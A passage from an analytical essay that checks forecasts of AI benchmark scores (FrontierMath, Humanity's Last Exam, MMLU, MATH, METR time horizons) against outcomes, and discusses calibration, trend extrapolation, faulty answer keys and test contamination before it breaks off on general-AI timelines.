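Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each question, and about 130 to 150 did so on each benchmark. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81% across the five benchmarks. That average is almost perfectly calibrated, but it is based on five outcomes in a single year, and the people who chose to give intervals may have been the more careful ones.

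### Before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than the table implies, because it combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced results for its new model o3. The announcement came on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. The organizers put o3's FrontierMath score at about 24%, twelve times the previous record.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The early forecasters expected a score of about 11% after a year, but o3 scored more than double that within weeks. The overall median of 40% came so close to the actual result because about a third of the respondents happened to answer before the announcement and two-thirds after it.

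Half of the later group's error may be due to a change in who ran the tests. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, but Epoch AI resolved the forecasting question with its own tests, on which o3 scored 18.7%. Respondents who answered after the announcement expected a gain of about 27 points over OpenAI's figure. The gain over o3's score on Epoch's tests was 22 points.

The choice of starting point also caused problems on SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents reasoned from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3. Binksmith and colleagues say this score did not count, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the rules allowed one. The highest eligible score in December was 62%. A respondent who added a normal year's progress to 71.7% would easily have reached a forecast near 90%.

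People who answered after the o3 results had a modest advantage in the ranking. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, came 41st of 413 overall and 8th of the 138 who answered before those results. Later participants therefore took 33 of the top 41 places, or 80%, while making up 67% of all participants.

Metaculus asked a separate group of forecasters the same question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The last recorded estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%, also very close to the actual result. Forecasters could update their estimates during the year, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast made in January.

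### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The same respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the benchmarks.

| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

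The revenue figures are annualized by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. As with Cybench, part of the error came from an outdated starting point, because OpenAI's share of the $4.7 billion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold, which explains the rest of the error. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, the worst result on any question.

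Public concern about AI rose much less than respondents expected. The measure was a regular Gallup poll in which people name the country's most important problem in their own words. Some respondents thought job losses and safety worries would push the share naming AI above 5%. People who think about AI every day may have overestimated how much other people think about it.

The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. On the squared-distance rule, the three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The weapons forecast accounts for most of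 the error, and without it the average is 0.14. The resolution of the weapons question is debatable, because OpenAI replaced its classification in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues thought at the time that the question could no longer be settled. Respondents had also given a 40% chance to an increase for persuasion, a category OpenAI then abolished.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam resembles MMLU more than anything in the AI Digest survey does. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

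The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. These scores were low partly because the organizers tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and experts then chose among these. Scores on such a test start near zero however capable the models are, so the first scores are a poor guide to how quickly later ones will rise.

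The preprint called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Soon after a Metaculus question on the best score opened in March 2025, 14 forecasters had a median of 64.6%, according to an early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025). By October, there were 54 forecasters and the median was 51.9%, with the middle half of the forecast between 40.1% and 62.5%.

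The outcome depends on whether models may use tools such as web search. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) records that the best score on the Center for AI Safety's own leaderboard at the start of February 2026 was 38.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The October median was almost 14 points above that score, which fell just below the crowd's 25th percentile. Google reported 45.8% for the same model when it could search the web and run code. xAI had announced 50.7% in July 2025 for a version of Grok 4 with tools, but only on the questions without images.

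The 50% prediction was about right for models with tools and clearly too high for models without them. "Plausible" is also too vague to score, as with the legal scholars' forecast of a bar exam pass. The version of the paper published in Nature in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, no longer contains the prediction, though it still says that models have quickly mastered earlier benchmarks. The highest score it lists is GPT-5's 25.3%.

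The confusion over scores grew in 2026. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that other rankings leave out models that use tools, or mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed a record of 64.7%, set by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For the same month, Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 46.4% as the best score on Scale AI's official board. A forecast of 55% would have been about 10 points too low by the first figure and 9 points too high by the second.

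Errors in the answer key also lower scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. Those subjects make up 18% of the exam, so errors there alone would lower a perfect candidate's score by about 5 points. Forecasters who expected models to approach 100% would have needed to account for these errors.

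### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and better-paid project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts, roughly once a month. Experts receive about $167 per survey, compared with the $8 to $20 per question that Hypermind's forecasters could expect on average in 2021. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

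The first survey asked about the best FrontierMath score on the benchmark's three original difficulty levels, which range from hard undergraduate to research-level problems. The record shown to participants was 19%.

| Date | Experts' median | Public's median | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | probably above 80% by September 2026 |
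| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | as above |

The 2025 forecasts looked accurate until shortly before the deadline. A Google model scored 29% in August, and that was still the record when the institute published the forecasts on 10 November. The final score was 10 percentage points above the experts' median and 14 above the public's. This was not very surprising, however, since the typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, which puts the outcome at about the 74th percentile.

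The longer-term forecasts were much less accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on a fourth level of FrontierMath. The first three levels are easier, and in June traders on Manifold had given a 99% chance that a model would reach 80% on them in 2026 (*What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*). AI has therefore almost certainly passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

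Manifold's traders had thought this more likely than the experts did. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* gave a 41% chance. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 70%, even with a deadline one year later.

In their written reasons, the experts with high forecasts pointed to the MATH benchmark, where scores had gone from 7% to 90% in three years, and to new models that reason at length before answering. Those with low forecasts thought that suitable training data was scarce or that the fastest progress was over. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

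LEAP's second survey asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven mathematics problems harder than any exam. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and, according to the news site Aigazine, a 20% chance by 2030. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

The fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted that the highest score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute took this as a sign that experts were substantially underestimating progress.

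A reader's comment on the institute's post gives reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The hard section had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means 5 correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With 15 problems, luck alone can easily move a score by 12 points. The record is also the highest score among many models, so it tends to benefit from luck, and the problems change every few months. The experts still underestimated the record, but their error is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

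### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 soon had the same problem on METR's time horizon, a measure with a different design. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The record had roughly doubled in under three weeks, an increase that panelists had expected to take about eight months.

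Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, made a similar error. Early in 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because recent progress might have been faster. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the forecast was already too low. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, has held up better. She predicted that the best model would reach 169 by the end of 2026, and the top score after GPT-6 Astra's release in September was 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

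AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion, and closed it on 25 January. Most of the answers cannot be scored until the year ends. One question is how quickly METR's time horizons will double. Manifold copied it as *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, and the market's prices imply a median doubling time of just under four months, compared with a little over six months on the trend Cotra had used.

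Benchmark forecasts can also fail when part of a question is annulled. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* drew 143 forecasters and asked for the records on four benchmarks before September 2026. Metaculus annulled the part about FrontierMath's fourth level, so forecasts for it were not scored. It may have done so because the test was revised, since OpenAI reported its September score on a second version of that level. In mid-August the figures for the other three were 91 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for a revised OSWorld and 81.9 for the Vals Index, a combined measure of practical tasks. These figures don't test foresight, because with two weeks left they mostly describe records that already existed.

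Annulled questions can bias the record of forecasting accuracy. If organizers annul questions mainly when a benchmark becomes too easy or its makers replace it, they will often remove the questions on which progress was fastest. The remaining questions would then make forecasters look less pessimistic than they were.

### Better forecasters or easier questions

The closer fit in 2025 does not necessarily mean that forecasters had become more skilled. Excluding RE-Bench, the AI Digest medians missed by an average of 10.1 points, compared with about 40 points for a forecast of no change from the records shown when the survey opened.

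They did no better than the simple rule of guessing that next year's record will be halfway between the current one and 100%, which requires no knowledge of AI. This rule would have missed by an average of 9.6 points if applied to the records when the survey opened, or 12.8 points if applied to o3's announced scores where those existed.

The same rule would have beaten the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecasts. It gives 53.5% for MATH in June 2022, when the outcome was 50.3% and the crowd's median was 12.7%. For MMLU it gives 74.5%, which is 7 points too high, while the crowd was 10 points too low. The rule benefits from hindsight and is not reliable. From o1's score, it would have predicted about 54% on Humanity's Last Exam, well above the best result without tools. But it suggests that the main change since 2021 is that forecasters now expect the error rate on a new benchmark to fall by about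 half in a year.

A short horizon helped, but it cannot fully explain why some forecasts were accurate. The Hypermind crowd missed on MATH by 38 points when forecasting only nine months ahead, whereas Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came within 5 points when forecasting almost a year ahead. LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts show the effect of the horizon more clearly, since the same experts answered for all three dates. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were 10 points too low, and by September 2026 AI scores had passed their median forecasts for both 2027 and 2030.

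AI Digest survey respondents who answered after the o3 results overestimated the FrontierMath outcome by about as much as LEAP's broader panel of experts underestimated it. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts for 2025 than the rest, but their average accuracy score was slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. In 2026, when progress on FrontierMath and METR's tasks was much faster, equally optimistic forecasters would have had a clear advantage.

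## Why forecasts of exam scores missed, and when they did not

Most forecasts of exam results underestimated progress, but for different reasons. The 2021 MATH forecast missed mainly because researchers found methods that forecasters could not have inferred from earlier scores. The virology forecast missed largely because the forecasters did not know how good existing models were. Several other explanations fit the errors but have little direct evidence.

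The table lists the main forecasts for exams and exam-like tasks. The horizon is the time from the forecast to the date it concerned.

| Forecasters | Made | Question | Horizon | Median or main forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Sept. 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 9 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Hypermind | Sept. 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 9 months | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 too low |
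| Hypermind | Sept. 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | 4 years | 52% | about 97% | 45 too low |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 months | 73% | 69.6% | 3 too high |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 11 months | 82% | 86.4% | 4 too low |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 months | 74% | 69.6% | 4 too high |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 11 months | about 83% | 86.4% | 3 too low |
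| Hypermind | Aug. 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 10 months | 64.1% | 69.6% | 6 too low |
| Hypermind | Aug. 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 10 months | 72.5% | 86.4% | 14 too low |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | MATH, June 2025 | 3 years | 88% | about 97% | 9 too low |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2025 | 3 years | 93% | at least 92.3% | about right |
| XPT AI experts | Oct. 2022 | MATH, 2024 | 2 years | 80% | about 91% | 11 too low |
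| XPT superforecasters | Oct. 2022 | MATH, 2024 | 2 years | below 80% | about 91% | over 11 too low |
| AI researchers | 2016 | History essay | 10 years | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Putnam competition | 34 years | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Putnam competition | 5 years | 2027 | 2025 | 2 years too late |
| OECD's experts | 2021 | Adult literacy and numeracy tests | 5 years | nearly all questions by 2026 | no official score | probably right |
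| Todai Robot project | 2011 | University of Tokyo exam | 10 years | by March 2022 (a target) | 2025 | 3 years too early |
| Bommarito and Katz | Late 2022 | US bar exam | up to 18 months | "quite possible" | March 2023 | right |
| Caplan | Jan. 2023 | Economics midterms | 6 years | half As by 2029 | first A in 2023 | too late |
| Biologists and superforecasters | Winter 2024–25 | Matching top virologists on the VCT | over 5 years | after 2030 | April 2025 | over 5 years too late |
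| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| LEAP experts | Mid-2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 6 months | 31% | 40.7% | 10 too low |
| LEAP experts | Mid-2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 5 years | 75% | probably above 80% by Sept. 2026 | too low |
| Metaculus | Oct. 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | under 3 months | 51.9% | 38.3% without tools | 14 too high |

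Seventeen of the 25 forecasts underestimated progress, four overestimated it, and four were about right. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because GPT-4 or a version of it produced the outcome in at least eight rows, so those results are not independent.

### Benchmarks and other measures of AI progress

If forecasters expected too little of AI in general, they should also have underestimated other signs of progress. The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, can be used to test this. It offered cash prizes and had 111 questions, with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

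Over all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. The outcomes fell about evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, as they should for an unbiased forecaster. But the results differed among the four types of question.

| Type of question | Example | Crowd's forecast of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low |
| Computing | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Too high |
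| Research output | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too high |
| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more benchmarks would have made the crowd look pessimistic. Prieto also doubts that some of the other questions measure AI progress. Several were about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Others were about the number of papers in a six-month period, which may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

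The tournament is still evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate everything connected with AI, as are 34 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus series. Those questions showed no bias, although there were too few to separate by type. Benchmark forecasts are also not always the least accurate. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents were fairly close on most benchmarks and furthest off on company revenue.

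The tournament's forecasts had no overall bias, but they were not very accurate. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, a forecast that spreads probability evenly gets zero, and higher is better. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all of the site's numerical questions, and about 30% of its forecasts did no better than an even spread. The forecasts' accuracy did not vary with how far ahead they were made. This fits the table above, where a nine-month forecast missed by 38 points and a three-year forecast missed by about one point.

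Prieto's results also show that some of the crowd's intervals were too narrow. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Narrow intervals make outcomes more likely to fall outside them, but they cannot explain why a median is too low. The AI Digest respondents' intervals for benchmark scores, by contrast, were well calibrated.

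### What a trend line would have predicted

The 2021 crowd could have forecast the MMLU score by extending a trend. GPT-2, from February 2019, scores 32.4%, and GPT-3, which the leaderboard dates to July 2020, scores 43.9%. That is a gain of 11.5 points in 17 months, or about 0.68 a month. At this rate, the score 23 months later, in June 2022, would be 43.9 + 23 × 0.68 = 59.5%. The crowd's median forecast of 57.1% was close to this, and the actual score of 67.5% was well above both.

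A straight-line forecast of a percentage score eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by extrapolating log-odds instead, after adjusting for lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, it scores 25 + 75k, so k = (score − 25)/75. The log-odds are ln(k/(1 − k)). For GPT-2, k is 0.099 and the log-odds are −2.21. For GPT-3, k is 0.252 and the log-odds are −1.09. The gain is 1.12 in 17 months, or 0.066 a month. At that rate, the log-odds reach 0.43 after another 23 months, which means a k of 0.61 and a score of about 70%.

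| Scores used | Target date | Straight line | Log-odds line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | June 2022 | 59–60% | 70% | 67.5% |
| GPT-2 and UnifiedQA | June 2022 | 66% | 76% | 67.5% |
| GPT-2 and Chinchilla | June 2023 | 82% | 83% | 86.4% |
| GPT-3 and Chinchilla | June 2023 | 85% | 84% | 86.4% |

MMLU progress sped up sharply after GPT-3 when measured in percentage points, but its pace hardly changed in log-odds, with a gain of 0.067 a month from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. The 2021 crowd may therefore have been wrong about MMLU because forecasters thought in percentage points, which understate progress when scores are near the guessing level.

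Choosing the scale and the data points after the fact makes extrapolation look better than it was in 2021. If UnifiedQA, which held the record when the contest opened, replaces GPT-3 in the data, the straight-line forecast is close to the outcome and the log-odds forecast is 9 points too high. The log-odds forecast is also sensitive to small errors in scores near the guessing level. The first one would have been 64% if GPT-2 had scored 2 points higher, and 78% if it had scored 2 points lower.

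By 2022 the data were better, and all four trend extrapolations for June 2023 come within 5 points of the actual score. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd gave similar numbers. Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% was 9 points below the lowest extrapolation, so extrapolation does not explain its second miss on MMLU.

MATH had no usable trend in 2021, when all the published scores came from the paper that introduced the benchmark. A version of GPT-2 held the record of 6.9%, and the newer and far larger GPT-3 had not beaten it, so a line through the two models' scores by date would have been flat or falling. The trend by model size was no more encouraging.

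Forecasters could still have looked at other new benchmarks. Owain Evans, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its first paper. The first big gain on MATH was about as large and took under 16 months. One example chosen after the result was known is weak evidence, but a forecaster who had collected many similar examples in 2021 would have had some reason to expect a large first gain.

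### Explanations with direct evidence

New methods, including the voting that Minerva used and no earlier published MATH result had, explain most of the MATH miss. They explain less of the first MMLU miss, because the scores of Gopher and Chinchilla continued the earlier trend in log-odds.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argues that careful reasoning does not protect forecasters from this kind of surprise, because updating on evidence works only if the truth is among the possibilities they are considering. He thinks that in AI it often is not. His example is the rise of large language models, which most observers failed to predict. But forecasters can leave some probability for large gains without knowing what will produce them, as Steinhardt did in 2022 when he raised his MATH forecast partly because he had underestimated progress before.

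Another well-supported cause of the misses is that progress came in jumps. Forecasts made in quiet periods tended to be too low, while some made just after a jump were slightly too high. The 2021 crowd made its forecasts during a long gap between record-setting language models. In July 2022, weeks after Minerva was announced, Steinhardt and Metaculus both gave MATH forecasts that were slightly too high. The AI Digest respondents' FrontierMath forecasts were far too low before OpenAI announced o3 and somewhat too high afterwards.

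Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a first-person example of the second kind of error. In May 2025, the analyst expected the FrontierMath record to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and he considered even 75% a reasonable forecast because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The final record was 40.7%. He thinks he read too much into o3, and that the difficulty levels did not separate the problems AI could solve from those it could not, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

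Jumps in scores are hard to time, but the 2021 forecasters could have estimated how often they occur. Three language models had set broad records in the 32 months before the contest closed, or about 1.1 a year. At that rate, the method Steinhardt used in 2022 gives a 57% chance (1 − e^(−0.84)) of at least one more in the next nine months. Because that chance was above half, a median forecast for MMLU should have included a new record-setting model.

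Forecasters' ignorance of current results is the clearest cause of the virology miss and explains about half of the error on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI reports that some respondents to that survey also based their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, on a record of 55%, because the organizers did not add o3's announced 72% until some weeks after the survey opened. Some forecasts for RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, exceeded its theoretical maximum of about 1.82, which respondents could have worked out from the survey's background notes.

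Knowing the current record score removes most of the forecast error when the deadline is near. When Barnett's MATH question closed, the crowd's forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. Not knowing the record does not explain the errors in the 2021 contest, because those forecasters had seen the current scores.

### Explanations that remain conjecture

Anchoring on the current score would produce forecasts that are too low. Hypermind's medians fit this pattern: they were only 6 points above the existing MATH record in 2021 and 5 points above the MMLU record in 2022. But a forecaster who had good reasons to expect slow progress would give the same numbers. The jump in FrontierMath forecasts after o3 could also reflect either anchoring on the new record or a reasonable response to new evidence. Distinguishing anchoring from reasonable judgment would require an experiment that showed the current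 score to only some forecasters.

Forecasts may also have been too low because the questions asked for the best score among many systems. Suppose five laboratories will each publish a model, with scores that vary independently around 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of the five will average about 69%, so a forecaster who predicts the score of a typical model will be about 9 points too low. Nobody has measured how much this effect contributed to the misses. The 2021 questions about vision benchmarks also asked for the best score, and the crowd came within 4 points on both.

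Low expectations about spending could also have mattered. The XPT participants expected the cost of the largest training runs to grow far more slowly than it had in the past, and they were cautious about efficiency. At the top of the experts' ranges in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, spending grows by 19.5% and algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Together these would double the effective computing power of the largest models each year, before any gain from cheaper chips. The bottom of Epoch's ranges gives slightly faster growth, about 2.2 times a year.

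This could help explain why the XPT forecasts for 2024 were too low, but nobody has shown that participants based their exam forecasts on their spending forecasts. It cannot explain why the 2021 MATH forecast was too low, because even the much smaller version of Minerva scored far above that forecast. Prieto also found that the Metaculus crowd overestimated progress in computing hardware, which is evidence against this explanation.

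Sempere suggests that successful forecasters learn habits on short-term questions, such as assuming that little will change, that serve them badly on AI. He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always gives it almost no chance will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The first forecaster has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of still being ahead after ten years. The superforecasters' low forecasts in the XPT fit this account, but Sempere gives no data to support it. Samotsvety, his forecasting group, was more optimistic about AI than the XPT's superforecasters, but its MATH forecast was still too low.

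### Which benchmarks people forecast and remember

Forecasting questions tend to be about new and difficult benchmarks, where a forecast can be far too low but not far too high. The best reported score never falls, so a forecast can be too high by at most its distance above the existing record. The 2021 crowd's MATH forecast of 12.7%, made when the record was 6.9%, could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Steinhardt's forecast of 73% a year later, when the record was 50.3%, could have been up to 23 points too high or 27 too low. Some of the difference between the two rounds therefore comes from how high the record already was.

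People also remember the failures better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 2021 contest as covering two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and omits the two vision benchmarks, on one of which progress was slower than the crowd expected. It also says that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in 2023, which is true of Hypermind but not of Steinhardt's and Metaculus's MATH forecasts.

Steinhardt's comment that results fell in the far right tail of forecasters' distributions described Hypermind's crowd. His evidence about what experts expected before Minerva came from conversations. In the XPT, the MATH result fell within the 90% intervals of both AI experts and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, reports that Steinhardt found both groups systematically too low on benchmarks such as MATH, with results in the far right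 tail of their distributions.

Scoring forecasts early adds to the imbalance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra checked ten of her predictions for 2026 five months before the year ended because one of them, that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, seemed to have failed. On inspection, the failure was less clear. The failed forecasts found in a summer check are mostly ones that were too cautious, because a prediction that AI will do something by December cannot fail until then, while a prediction that it won't can fail at any time.

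### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Forecasters had to predict reported scores, which depend on the quality of the questions as well as the ability of the models. Faulty answer keys lower the scores of strong models, and models score higher on questions they have seen before.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors, such as a wrong official answer, two right answers or missing context. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the full virology sample and 91% on the questions without errors.

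A perfect candidate would score 93.5% on MMLU if it matched the official answer on none of the faulty questions, and about 95% if it matched a quarter of them by luck. This ceiling hardly affected the 2022 forecasts, when the record was 67.5%, but it mattered a great deal for 2025. Extending the log-odds line from GPT-2 and Chinchilla to June 2025 gives 96%, which is above the ceiling. The highest score on record was 92.3%. Metaculus's forecast of 93% was closer than the trend partly because the faulty questions limited scores.

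*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that mistakes in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and in the arithmetic set GSM8K reappear in later benchmarks built from those datasets. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high-school mathematics that an earlier systematic revision had missed.

Marking programs can also be wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that a widely used program accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions, and they helped its developers fix it in 2025. The MATH records came from laboratories' own papers, so this fault may not have affected them.

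The effect of leaked questions on scores is harder to assess. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates, from a sample of 1,000 questions, that about 0.6% of MMLU's questions were in GPT-4's training data. If GPT-4 got all of those right only because it had seen them, its score of 86.4% would have been about 0.6 points lower without them. But the true share may be higher, because searches for matching text can miss reworded copies.

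Gema and colleagues noticed a possible sign of memorization. On professional law and formal logic, some models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model should rarely give a wrong official answer unless it has seen it. But many of the law questions are faulty because they omit the jurisdiction, and a model that assumes American law could reach the official answer to these without having seen it.

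Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, wrote a new test in MMLU's style and kept its questions secret. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. This 14.6-point gap overstates the effect of leakage, because Zhao and colleagues also chose harder questions and often replaced an option with "None of the other choices". Llama-2-70B, an older and much weaker model, lost 16.7 points, which suggests that the new test was harder for models in general.

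A better comparison uses the same questions with different wording. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU. They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found an average boost of 18.7 points. Among the public models, the typical boost was zero, and 95% of the measured boosts were at most 3.5 points.

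This is good evidence that most of these models had no large advantage over Llama-2 from training on the test questions, but forecasts concern absolute scores. Xiao and Cheng compared each model with a version of Llama-2 that they treated as uncontaminated. If that version had also been trained on the questions, the comparison would miss any boost shared by all the models. The sample also did not include GPT-4 or the other closed models that set the records.

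Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test, and with about 100 they rose almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and larger ones gained more from the same number of copies, so a record-setting model might need far fewer than 100 copies to score almost as high as possible.

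Leakage could therefore explain part of the 10-point MMLU miss in 2022, though nobody has shown that it did. It is much less likely to explain the MATH miss, which was twice as large as the boost Xiao and Cheng measured after deliberate training on test questions.

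## What the misses imply for forecasts of general capability

If forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on exams, their dates for general AI, meaning a system that can do most human intellectual work, may also be too late. The exam record supports moving those dates earlier, but by much less than the MATH miss alone would suggest. The forecasters who changed their dates most in 2026 did so mainly because of other evidence.

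### From exam scores to general AI

Many of the dates this argument would correct are decades away. According to Hadshar, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when most of them would agree that general AI exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

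The inference from exams to these dates needs four premises:

- Exam forecasts were too low because of a real bias, and not just bad luck.
- Forecasters have not already corrected the bias.
- The people who forecast general AI share the bias, or use methods that produce it.
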